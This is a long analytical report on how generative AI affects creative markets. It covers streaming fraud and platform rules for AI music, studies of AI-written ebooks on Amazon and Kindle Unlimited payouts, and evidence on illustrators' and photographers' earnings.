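Deezer found that up to 85% of its streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had used software or paid accounts to play them. If the same proportion holds now, real people's plays of AI tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on Deezer, which is close to Apple's figure.

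The fraud works because the pro-rata rule lets an account generate far more in royalties than it pays in subscription fees. A service usually counts a play after 30 seconds, so an account that plays 31-second tracks day and night makes about 84,000 plays a month. At 0.55 cents each, those plays earn $460 on a $10 subscription. If the service instead divided each subscriber's money among the artists she played, the account could earn back at most $5.50.

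A fraudster who plays one song 84,000 times will soon attract attention. It is safer to spread the plays over many songs, and a song generator can supply as many as needed. Spotify's threshold of 1,000 streams per track limits how far the plays can be spread. One account makes about a million plays a year, enough to bring roughly 1,000 tracks up to the threshold.

At present, AI music costs human artists little through dilution. Deezer does not pay for plays it identifies as fraudulent. If the remaining AI plays make up 0.3% of streams, the singer's label in the example loses $165 of its $55,000. Wendel also cites an estimate by CISAC, the international federation of authors' societies, that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue, up to €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. AI tracks would need about a quarter of all paid streams to cause a loss that large through dilution alone.

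The low figures may be misleading for two reasons, though. Most listening goes to older music, while AI tracks are nearly all new. If a quarter of all streams are of recent releases, a 2% share of all streams is 8% of the streams that new human artists are competing for. Deezer has also kept AI tracks out of its recommendations since 2025, so its figures don't measure how much AI music people would play if it appeared on their playlists.

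Listeners may object less in practice than they do in surveys. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), which Ipsos conducted for Deezer with 9,000 people in eight countries, found that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer then checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October, and 57% had at least one such track. Since a single track counts, AI music could still be a tiny share of their listening. In an earlier Ipsos test, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from a human one. Deezer sells its detection software, so it has some interest in making the problem look large, but its upload figures are in line with Tidal's.

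### Five platforms, five rules

Bandcamp banned AI music in January 2026 and Apple Music began tagging it in March, according to Stereogum's *Tidal Says It Won't Monetize AI-Generated Music* (2026). Tidal stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated tracks in June, as Constantin reported in *TIDAL will cut off royalties for AI-generated music and badge every track* (2026). In November it announced that it would delete these tracks, about 27 million in all, according to Resnikoff's *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026).

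| Platform | Is a fully AI-generated track available? | Does the platform recommend it? | Does it earn royalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Yes, with a label, unless linked to fraud or unplayed for six months | No | Yes, for genuine streams |
| Spotify | Yes | Not by default if the artist is an "AI Persona" | Yes, from 1,000 streams a year |
| Apple Music | Yes, with a tag | No ban announced | No ban announced |
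| Tidal | No, from 9 December 2026 | No | No, since June 2026 |
| Bandcamp | No | No | No |

In July, Deezer began deleting AI music used for fraud, PCW Plus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported. Spotify labels artists whose identity appears to be AI-generated. In October the company said it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks", according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks* (2026). Spotify did not say what period that figure covers, as EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out, and it may include spam made without AI. The 50 million tracks that Spotify excluded from recommendations this year may still be on the service.

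A platform can base its rule on who made a track or on how many people play it, and both approaches have drawbacks. Hypebot's *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem* (2026) favours Tidal's approach and complains that Spotify and Apple Music treat the lack of listeners as the problem. An audience threshold denies royalties to spammers, but also to a human songwriter with 600 plays from loyal listeners. A ban on AI music spares the songwriter only if the platform can identify AI music accurately. Deezer receives up to 90,000 human tracks on a peak day, and a detector that was wrong about 1% of them would flag 900. Spotify says that detection will get harder as the technology improves, which is why it also looks at upload patterns and listeners' behaviour.

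### Where the song came from

None of these rules distinguishes between open and closed models. Under the platforms' chosen policies, a song made with either Suno's closed service or MiniMax's open-weight model will earn nothing on Tidal but can earn royalties on Deezer if real people play it.

The price of the tool matters much less. A fraudster who paid ten cents a song for 1,000 songs would spend $100, and the account that plays them would bring in about $5,600 a year. A free open model would save him the $100. It would save an honest musician the same amount, but she would still have to find listeners through the platform's recommendations.

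Openness could still affect how well the rules work. Labels can press the owner of a closed service to mark songs or limit downloads, and some of their agreements with AI firms cover these points, but they cannot press the users of an open model in the same way. Deezer says it can detect the output of Suno, Udio and Riffusion, and could do the same for almost any similar tool if it had examples to learn from. Deezer can run an open model itself to generate as many examples as it needs, but users can retrain the model until its output no longer resembles those examples. No platform has published figures that separate tracks made with open models from those made with closed ones, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

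Spotify is preparing to sell its own AI tool. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) reports that the company is considering charging subscribers $4 to $5 a month to make new versions of existing songs. Spotify would collect a fee from the people who make the tracks, as the owner of any closed model does. Unlike Suno or MiniMax, it would also decide how much those tracks earn on the largest streaming service and whether anyone hears them.

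## Generative AI in the market for books

Amazon is to self-published authors roughly what Spotify is to musicians. By one trade estimate, it accounts for about two-thirds of the world's ebook sales, and authors have been able to sell books there without a publisher since the Kindle launched in late 2007. Two research teams released large studies of this market in 2026. One found that authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have published more since its release, and the other found that novels written without AI now earn less than in 2023.

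### Three times as many ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, used Amazon's search results to count new English-language ebooks. Releases held at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025. They then drew about 330,000 titles at random from the ten million released since 2020. Amazon does not publish sales, so they used the number of reader ratings instead, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale.

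They also ran the first 1,000 words of more than 50,000 books through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Almost no books released before 2023 contained AI text. The share was 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and it passed 60% during 2025. Releases grew fastest in nonfiction. The peak month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the peak month of 2022, but only 1.3 times as many new literature and fiction books.

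Amazon disputes the tripling. According to FlowingData (2026), the company told the *New York Times* that its own figures showed less growth but would not share them. Counts of ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify books, also show less growth. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that the number of self-published titles with an ISBN rose by 43.5% between 2022 and 2025, and the number of traditionally published ones by 10%. Many authors who publish only on Kindle never get an ISBN, which may explain most of the difference.

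Readers use AI books much less than other books. Books with AI text get about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Much of this gap reflects which authors use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors from book to book in eight narrow categories. AI books there had 89% fewer ratings than other books in 2023, but only 35% fewer than other books by the same author. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by earlier authors, and the more successful earlier authors were less likely to use it. The 89% gap had narrowed to 78% by 2025. Authors' experience with AI explained little of the improvement, so better models probably account for most of it.

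### A shrinking estimate of readers' gain

The estimate of what readers gain from AI has fallen with each revision of the paper. In January, before running any AI detection, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. By 1 May the figure was 5% to 10%, according to NBER's summary of the paper, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). A revision later that month compared each year's releases with and without the AI books the detector had identified, and put the gain at 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The newest version calls the gain modest and replaces "quality" with "usage" in the title, which is more accurate because ratings show how many people read a book, not how good it is.

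The May figures can also be used to estimate how many readers human authors lost. Reimers and Waldfogel used a version of the logit model in which a parameter between 0 and 1 describes how much new books compete with each other rather than with everything else people could buy, and they set it at 0.443. The 7.23% then implies that AI books received about 12% of all use of 2025 releases. A little over half of that was new demand, and the rest came from human-written books, which lost about 5% of their readers. The loss is 3% if new books compete less with each other (0.25) and 9% if they compete more (0.75). These losses are averages over all categories, including many that AI has barely entered.

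### Sales records for 14,419 novels

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, had data closer to real income. One of the five largest publishers gave them a panel of daily Amazon sales, prices and sales ranks. From it they randomly sampled 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, mostly romance, fantasy and crime. They left out books that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, since those sell almost nothing. They ran the full text of every novel through Pangram, chapter by chapter. None of the novels carried a notice about AI.

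They sorted the books by the share of passages that Pangram flagged.

| Flagged share of the text | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% ("light") | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% ("substantial") | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These figures cover pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared books released in 2023 and 2025 over the same launch period. Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres overall and in seven of eight among books with no AI text, so the decline does not come only from adding poorly selling AI books to the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text arrived latest and was least common, and where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%.

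### Growth figures that depend on the starting date

The paper's most quoted numbers are weaker evidence. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of released books in the sample grew 38.3-fold, the number selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold, and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the last two figures as a sign that revenue per book had fallen.

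But the sample contains no book published before January 2023, so its catalogue would have grown quickly from almost nothing even without AI. If authors had released the same number of books every month, the catalogue would have been 13 times as large after 39 months as after three. The 38-fold growth combines this effect with a roughly threefold rise in average monthly releases. That rise looks high beside Reimers and Waldfogel's counts, in which monthly releases at their late-2025 peak were about two and a half times the level at the end of 2022. Genre fiction may have grown faster than other books, or the panel may be missing some early titles.

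The comparison of selling titles with revenue has the same problem. Suppose authors release 1,000 novels every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter of the data, 1,000 titles earn $1 million. In the thirteenth, 13,000 titles earn $2.2 million. Revenue per selling title has fallen by 83%, although each new novel earns as much as new novels did before.

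The starting date also affects turnover among top sellers. Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the 25 best-selling sampled books in each genre and found that, early in the period, few of those without AI text kept their places from one quarter to the next. But the sample then included only a few months of older releases, so each new batch would have displaced many of them anyway.

The launch-period results, including the shares in the table above and the fall in revenue per book, avoid this problem because they compare books over their first 90 days. The rise in AI's share of sales, from almost nothing to about 20% by mid-2026, is also real, but it covers only recent books. Readers buy many older novels too, so AI's share of total sales is smaller.

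The launch-period comparison also has weaknesses. Revenue per book rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, for books with and without AI text, even though AI was already spreading fast in 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared groups of books rather than following individual authors. If some successful novelists started using AI in 2025, they would have left the "no AI" group and lowered its average even if their own income had not fallen. The fantasy result makes a general slump in self-publishing less likely, but it covers only one genre, and a fashion for fantasy would have produced the same result. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational.

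### Publishing more and earning less

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they measured different things.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | All kinds of ebook, including those that never sell | Self-published genre fiction with at least some sales |
| Text checked | First 1,000 words | Whole book |
| Counted as an AI book | Any AI text | More than 25% of passages |
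| Measure of success | Number of ratings | Copies sold multiplied by price |
| Result for books without AI text | Number and usage stable | Revenue per book down in most genres |

AI books make up more than half of recent releases in one study and a fifth of the books in the other because their samples differ. AI text is more common in travel guides and computing manuals than in novels, and only Reimers and Waldfogel's sample could include books that never sell.

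Authors' income can also fall while their output rises. Suppose a novelist used to publish two books a year that earned $20,000 each. Competition from AI books cuts this to $17,000 each, and she adds a third book, written with AI, that earns $5,000. She now publishes 50% more books but earns $39,000 instead of $40,000. Her output matches the newest finding from Reimers and Waldfogel, who report that earlier authors have released more books while the number without AI text has stayed the same. They did not measure those authors' incomes or working hours.

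It is harder to explain why human-written books have kept their readers but lost revenue. The reason may be that the two studies average differently. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of ratings, which gives a hit little more weight than an ordinary book. Chakrabarty and colleagues averaged dollars, so hits dominate the result. Suppose nine novels earn $1,000 each and a tenth earns $91,000. If the tenth's earnings fall to $51,000, average revenue falls by 40%, but an average of logarithms implies a fall of only about 6%. A loss concentrated among the better-selling novels would therefore show up clearly in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study and hardly at all in Reimers and Waldfogel's. Cheaper entry should produce that kind of loss, since in theory it takes most from established successes.

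### What the detector can miss

Both teams relied on Pangram, so an error in it would affect both. In its maker's tests, the latest version wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. Pangram also found almost no AI text in books from before ChatGPT, which is independent evidence that false alarms are rare.

Even rare errors add up over a whole novel, though, because a single flagged passage moves a book out of the "no AI" group. If a novel has 200 passages and each has a 0.04% chance of a false alarm, about 8% of entirely human novels would end up in the "light" group. Hardly any would reach the "substantial" group by chance, since that takes more than 50 false alarms in one book. The main result also holds at cut-offs other than 25%. With a cut-off of 50%, AI books make up 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue, and with a cut-off of 10%, they make up 24.9% of titles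 and 15.2% of revenue.

Undetected AI text is the more serious risk. Authors can edit or disguise it, and the first 1,000 words may not resemble the rest of the book. An author who uses AI only to plan the plot also leaves little for a detector to find. Suppose that 10% of the 2025 novels in the "no AI" group were really AI books and earned half as much as the others. The group's average revenue would fall by 5% even if human authors earned as much as before. Undetected AI books could therefore explain a small decline in revenue but not a large one.

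### Human hits and prolific publishers

Humans still write most best-selling novels. Books without AI text made up 63% of Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample and 73% of its top 5% by launch sales, while books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the sample and 10% of the top 5%. Reimers and Waldfogel found that faster growth in releases did not make the 200 most-used books in each category and month more popular, though it raised usage further down the ranking. So far, AI has added many books of middling popularity and few hits, which is closer to Zhang and Zhang's account, in which AI quality is capped, than to a flood of unexpected best sellers.

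Some people nevertheless earn a lot from AI books. Of 824 bylines that released a book with substantial AI text, 385 later released more, and 287 of those increased their monthly output. The most productive quarter of the 385 accounted for 60.5% of the later AI books. A novelist who uses the name Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 a book. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), which relays a report in the *Guardian*, Hart says that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish at least once a month. Authors who publish this often can use AI in place of ghostwriters. Hart says that some hire more than a dozen to keep up.

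An AI byline can earn a lot from a few books. Readers spent $1.7 million on the highest-earning one, which had eight titles. The best-selling single AI book brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies. These are gross figures from the first 12 months for the 15 most successful bylines and books, not the typical AI author.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of the text in books consists of rare expressions, meaning runs of at least five words that appear in no more than five books on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. These expressions made up 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books without AI text, and 19.1% in a group of prize-winning or shortlisted literary novels. Among AI best sellers, the share also rose with revenue. This does not prove that a model copied any particular book, and human genre writers also reuse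 a lot of phrasing. But it gives some support to authors who say that AI books earn money from their work, a claim that courts have begun to consider in cases such as Kadrey v. Meta.

### What Amazon keeps

Amazon earns a commission on a book whether a person or an AI wrote it. It pays authors 70% or 35% of an ebook's list price, depending on the option they choose and where the buyer lives. On the $643,000 best seller, Amazon's share would be at least $193,000. Amazon gains if AI books lead people to buy more ebooks, and loses nothing if they replace human-written books at the same price. But it could earn less if cheap AI books displace more expensive ones. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, the average AI book cost $7.93 and the average human-written book $16.53.

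Amazon's rules on AI are mild. Self-publishers must tell Amazon if AI generated their text, but not if it only assisted them, and Amazon does not tell buyers. Rogelberg reports that the company also limits self-publishers to three new titles a day, which allows more than 1,000 a year, five times what Hart is said to have released. Deezer labels AI songs and keeps them out of its recommendations, so a musician on Deezer has some protection that a novelist on Amazon lacks. Tuhin Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that an unknown author's book may not appear in the "related books" listing, because so many AI titles match the same search terms.

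### Kindle Unlimited's shared pool

Many self-published novelists earn much of their income from Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets members read any enrolled ebook. Amazon announces a fund each month and divides it in proportion to pages read. Written Word Media, which tracks the payments, lists a fund of $58.1 million and a rate of $0.004303 a page for June 2025. A subscriber who finished a 300-page novel therefore earned its author $1.29, compared with up to $3.49 from a sale at $4.99.

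The formula resembles the pro-rata rule in music, so AI books can lower a novelist's pay even if she keeps all her readers. If a million pages a month earn her $4,303, and AI books add 5% to the total pages that subscribers read, she earns $4,098 from an unchanged fund. If subscribers read AI books instead of hers, she is paid for fewer pages, whatever the rate per page.

So far there is no sign that the per-page rate is falling. *KU or wide, and how I'd decide*, a forum post by Breed, gives a rate of $0.005007 for an October, probably October 2025. Amazon reports that authors earned $67.0 million from the programme in June 2026, 15% more than the fund a year earlier, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Spotify passes on a share of its revenue, whereas Amazon sets the size of its fund and can keep the rate up by adding money, although this cannot restore the reading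 time an author loses to other books.

The sales data are consistent with AI books drawing subscribers away from human-written ones. Books without AI text have a smaller lead over books with substantial AI text in the genres where the most titles belong to Kindle Unlimited than in those where the fewest do. The difference is 8.5 percentage points for copies sold and 8.4 points for revenue. One explanation is that subscribers risk only their time by trying an unfamiliar author. The evidence is thin because it compares two groups drawn from only eight genres, and Chakrabarty and colleagues do not claim that the subscription caused the difference. Their data also do not separate purchases from subscribers' reading. If the panel counts a borrowed book as a full-price sale, it overstates what authors in the programme earn.

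*Kindle+ for Authors* (Caron, 2026) explains that on 22 October 2026 Amazon renamed the subscription Kindle+ and added audiobooks for American members. Authors now earn from the same fund whether subscribers read a page or listen to it, but Amazon counts only each subscriber's first pass through a page. Caron, who coaches self-published authors, considers the change neutral to good for those who take part. Robinson (2026), in *Is Kindle+ Paying You Less for Page Reads?*, notes that audiobooks read by Virtual Voice, Amazon's AI narrator, joined automatically if the ebook was already enrolled. Unless Amazon adds enough to the fund to cover the listening, authors without an audiobook will bear part of its cost.

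### What authors write with

Neither research team could tell which AI model had written a book, so their results do not separate open models from closed ones. Surveys suggest that closed models dominate. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them exclusively self-published, in which 45% used AI for their work. Of those, 85% used ChatGPT. Some may also have used open models, and the survey is old for this market, but the surge in AI books evidently did not need open models to begin.

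The cost of a subscription is one reason. If an author pays $20 a month and releases one book a month, six sales at $4.99 cover the fee. A free open model would save that $20, which matters to an author whose books sell five copies each but hardly to a publisher who sells 250. Most of the books it added would probably be at the very bottom of the market, where they take few sales from anyone.

Narration is different because Amazon owns both the tool and the store. A human narrator can cost thousands of dollars, while Amazon's Virtual Voice has no upfront fee. But according to Caron, authors who use Virtual Voice receive 40% of audiobook sales, while those who pay a narrator and sell exclusively through Amazon's audiobook service now receive 50%. On 1,000 audiobooks at $10 each, the difference is $1,000. An author could use an open-weight voice model instead, but she would avoid the lower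 rate only if Amazon accepted the recording on the same terms as a human performance.

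## Generative AI in image markets and in artists' earnings

Illustrators and photographers faced AI competition a few months before novelists did. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. By the end of that year, events on four websites had produced changes that economists could measure.

| Site | What happened | What researchers compared | Data end |
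|---|---|---|---|
| Pixiv, a gallery for anime and manga art | The image generator NovelAI launched on 3 October 2022 | Illustrators with comic artists | March 2023 |
| Mihuashi, a Chinese site for commissioning art | Hackers leaked NovelAI's model on 6 October 2022 | Character portraits with wallpapers | February 2023 |
| DeviantArt, an online art community | The site launched its own generator on 11 November 2022 | Digital artists with craft makers | December 2023 |
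| A large stock-image site | The site announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images | Ordinary images with brand-related ones | 2024 |

All four studies cover tools from 2022 and 2023, when Pixiv users could still identify an undeclared AI picture by noticing that a character had six fingers. Image models have improved a great deal since, so their effects on human artists may now be larger.

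### A stock-image site admits AI

The stock-image site offers nearly half a billion pictures and videos to businesses, journalists and bloggers, who pay a monthly subscription. It charges the same for every image, and sellers keep 33% of the net price. On a $30 plan for ten images, the seller receives about $1 for each image used and the site keeps $2. According to Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, most sellers are individuals or groups of two or three people, though a few larger firms employ many photographers.

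The site began accepting AI images about six months after its announcement, on condition that sellers labelled them. It still bans AI images that show real brands or illustrate the news. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used this ban for a difference-in-differences comparison. They collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, with the 395 brand terms, such as Starbucks and Chanel, as the control group. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives revised estimates from a later version of the study.

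| Change relative to brand-related markets | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Sellers not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Images sold | +39% (+48% when converted) | +82% |
| Images sold that were made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 39% needs converting because it is a change in the logarithm of sales, which understates a large rise.

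In both the 2025 and 2026 versions, buyers bought more images, and sellers who avoided AI sold fewer in total. The effect on the average seller is less certain. In the 2025 figures, the number of sellers grew faster than sales, so sales per seller fell by about a fifth. In the 2026 figures, sales grew faster, and sales per seller rose by about a quarter. Among sellers not using AI, sales and the number of sellers fell by almost the same proportion in the 2026 version, which suggests that those who stayed sold about as much as before. These are rough calculations from averages across many small markets.

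The sales figures are also less reliable than the counts of sellers. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed that any sale came in the month of publication. When they spread sales over later months, based on delays in a smaller sample, the rise in total sales shrank to about 13%, while the fall for images made without AI stayed at about a third. Comparison with the control group may exaggerate that fall, since photographers who give up on ordinary images may start selling brand-related ones, which face no competition from AI.

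Many of the sellers who left did so before the site opened to AI. In the six months between the announcement and the opening, the number of sellers not using AI fell by about 16%. Some evidently left because they expected the competition, before they had lost many sales to it.

Goldberg and Lam warn that niche markets tip almost completely to AI. Their estimates suggest that the arrival of AI sellers drives this more than the departure of other sellers. When they split the search terms at the median size of 374 images, new images rose by about 163% in the smaller markets and 85% in the larger ones, while the number of sellers not using AI fell by 18% and 25% respectively. Photographers in small markets are therefore more likely than those in larger ones to find their work surrounded by AI images, but less likely to leave the site. On average across all the ordinary markets, 64% of new images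 were still made without AI.

The site takes its two-thirds on AI-generated images as well as photographs. It also builds its own AI tools, so it may earn money from generating images as well as selling them. Goldberg and Lam did not record which model made each image. The generators they mention as examples (DALL-E, Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly) are all closed, so open models may have contributed little to the surge of AI images.

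### Illustrators on Pixiv

Illustrators post pictures on Pixiv, where anyone can view them for free, to find an audience for their paid subscriptions, commissions and printed books. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied what happened to these illustrators after the launch of NovelAI, a paid service that could draw convincing anime characters for as little as $10 a month.

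The same tool was much less useful for comics because it drew each picture afresh, so a character's clothes or hairstyle could change between panels. In November 2022, AI made about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv and 4% of new comics. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the control group. Their data covered every post, from about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who were on the site before the launch.

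Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The fall was 14.3% for commercial illustrators, who mostly linked their posts to shops or paid subscriptions, and 9.4% for the others. But the 14.3% is partly due to commercial comic artists, who posted about 12% more after the launch than other comic artists did. The figures therefore don't show that commercial illustrators cut their own output more than other illustrators did.

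Attention fell further than output. Each illustration received about 30% fewer new bookmarks a month than it would have had it followed the same trend as comics. Bookmarks bring no money, but illustrators need viewers before they can sell them anything. Illustrators of the characters that AI users copied most, such as those from the game *Genshin Impact*, lost the most bookmarks. Their uploads also fell more, though that link is weaker. Many of the most exposed illustrators responded by drawing characters from a wider range of series and avoiding the descriptive tags that AI users favoured.

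Fewer than 0.5% of the established artists switched to posting mainly AI pictures. The study could not detect artists who used AI only for sketches, so the true number of users is higher. Newcomers made almost 90% of the AI illustrations. Illustrators who joined after the launch and used AI posted an average of 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

### A leak that made NovelAI free

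NovelAI was a closed service for only three days. On 6 October 2022, hackers broke into its server and released the model and its training code, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). Anyone could then download the model and run it without paying. NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, later asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove links to its leaked "model and development code".

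The main analysis by Kim and colleagues treats the launch as the event and does not mention the leak. Both happened in the first week of October, and the data are monthly, so the analysis cannot separate their effects. Presumably, some of the people who posted AI pictures on Pixiv were subscribers and others used the leaked copy. The 10.1% fall is therefore the combined effect of a closed service and a free copy of it.

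Even without the leak, NovelAI would not be a clean test of a closed model, because its developers started from Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, and trained it further on anime pictures. Nieman Lab describes other start-ups doing the same in 2022, several of them focused on anime and manga. Without an open model to build on, NovelAI might have arrived later or not at all.

The leak had a clearer effect in China. Zhang and colleagues explain that the country had no image generator of its own at the time, and that language, payment and policy barriers kept people from using foreign ones. They studied Mihuashi, where customers post a job with a budget and choose among the artists who apply. Comparing full-length character portraits, which NovelAI drew well, with wallpapers, which it did not, they reported that prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose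 by 56%. These too are changes in logarithms, equivalent to a 47% fall in prices, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue.

That is roughly what theory predicts when every artist gets the same tool. Competition passes much of the saving to customers, who then order more. An artist whose price has halved earns more per hour only if AI more than halves the time she spends on each picture, and the study has no data on working time.

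The price of the tool seems to have mattered little. The average budget for a portrait fell by about 650 yuan, or $92, while a month of NovelAI would have cost $10 to $25. If Chinese artists could have subscribed to the closed service, competition among them would probably have cut prices almost as much. The leaked weights gave them access to a model that its owner could not sell them. Openness can matter a great deal where a closed service is unavailable, but very little where people can pay for a subscription.

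These estimates are fragile. Zhang and colleagues had only one category of picture in each group, so anything else that made portraits popular that autumn would look like an effect of AI. Their standard error for the fall in price, about two trillionths of a yuan, is implausibly small because they compared only two categories. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders afterwards, but newcomers had less than five months to compete with them.

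### Artists who held work back

DeviantArt ran its own generator, DreamUp, and announced that artists' pictures would be available as training data unless the artists opted out. It reversed that default after two days, but many artists had already stopped posting or closed their accounts. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compares digital artists on the site with people who make jewellery, dolls and woodwork by hand. Everyone in both groups had appeared in the site's daily showcase, and none used AI. Digital artists' uploads fell by 21% relative to the craft makers'.

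The estimated size of the fall depends on the statistical method. A simpler regression gives 12%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Capping the values for the most extreme months gives 10% to 14%.

Lin also tracked 1,467 of these artists on Instagram, where their uploads hardly changed. Digital artists were apparently still making pictures but withholding some from DeviantArt. Lin attributes this to anger or worry about AI training, and finds no sign that AI pictures were drawing viewers away. On Pixiv, by contrast, the loss of bookmarks suggests that competition for attention played a part.

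Artists reacted similarly on LOFTER, a Chinese art site that introduced a generator in March 2023. According to Lin, a study of the site found that artists published 40% to 50% less and did not return to their old rate after LOFTER removed the tool. The published version is by Runshan Fu, Anindya Ghose and Hongxian Huang (NYU Stern, 2026). According to its abstract, as given by Compass Lexecon (2026), creators were responding more to what the site's position on AI signalled than to the tool itself.

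A fall in uploads is a poor measure of lost income, because an illustrator who moves her new work from DeviantArt to Instagram may lose a few customers or none. The stock-image study is better evidence on income because it counts sales, although licence fees may be only a small part of what a photographer earns.

### Artists' pay in national statistics

Official data have so far shown little damage to American artists' pay. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, compared artistic occupations from 2017 to 2024 according to how many of their tasks a large language model could do or help with. Through 2023 the difference in earnings between more and less exposed occupations stayed near zero, and some estimates were slightly positive. The evidence on employment was mixed, and in some versions of the analysis employment grew more slowly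 in exposed occupations in 2023.

This can be reconciled with the platform studies. The exposure ranking concerns text models, so it may rank an illustrator as barely exposed even though image models threaten her work directly. The method also compares artists with other artists, so if AI had cut every artist's pay by 5%, the estimated effect of exposure would be zero.

Averages can also hide losses. Suppose eight illustrators earn $50,000 each and two earn $20,000, so the average is $44,000. If AI drives the two out of the profession, the average rises to $50,000, although nobody is better off. The sellers who left the stock-image site seem to have been those with weaker pictures, a pattern that would raise the average in the same way.

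Salaried jobs also adjust slowly, whereas clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately. One of Makridis's two main sources covers only people on a payroll, though the other includes the self-employed. Studies of online freelance marketplaces find larger effects. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research finding that image generators significantly reduced employment and earnings for artistic freelancers, and that job postings for image creation fell by 17%.

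Makridis found a clearer link between exposure to generative AI and working hours than between exposure and pay. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, he suggests that artists may be doing more drafts and more coordination without earning more for it. For example, if an artist still earns $50,000 a year but works 2,200 hours instead of 2,000, her hourly pay falls from $25 to $22.73. If he is right, artists would be losing rent even when their annual earnings are stable, because they value the extra time they spend working.

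### What artists report

Artists report much worse effects than the official data show. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those who answered, 54% said AI had reduced their income, and 43% reported no effect either way. But 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 75% said their job or client base was less secure. Opportunities may shrink before income does, because an illustrator can live on existing contracts for a while after new enquiries stop.

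The answers also differ by type of client. One illustrator said that publishers strictly forbid AI, while advertisers are more relaxed. Several artists reported that clients now send them AI-generated pictures to work from. A printmaker said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers, who wanted something handmade. Employers with salaried staff were more likely than freelancers' clients to encourage artists to use AI, often over the artists' objections.

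These percentages do not describe artists in general. The researchers recruited mostly through one researcher's social networks and told people the survey was about AI's effect on their work, which probably attracted those with strong feelings about it. In this group, 85% never used generative AI. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite an Adobe survey of 16,000 "creators" in which 86% did use it, but Adobe sells AI tools, and its "creators" can include anyone who posts videos. The difference between the two figures probably has more to do with whom each survey reached than with any change in artists' habits.

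Adobe's later research has a similar weakness. *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. That is a short period, and a count of vacancies does not measure what the jobs pay or how many freelancers they replaced.

### Do AI users earn more?

Comparing artists who use AI with artists who do not can mislead, because people choose whether to use it. Suppose one illustrator earned $40,000 before she took up AI and $42,000 afterwards, while another, who never used it, went from $30,000 to $32,000. A survey taken at the end would find that the AI user earns $10,000 more, but both incomes rose by $2,000, so AI made no difference.

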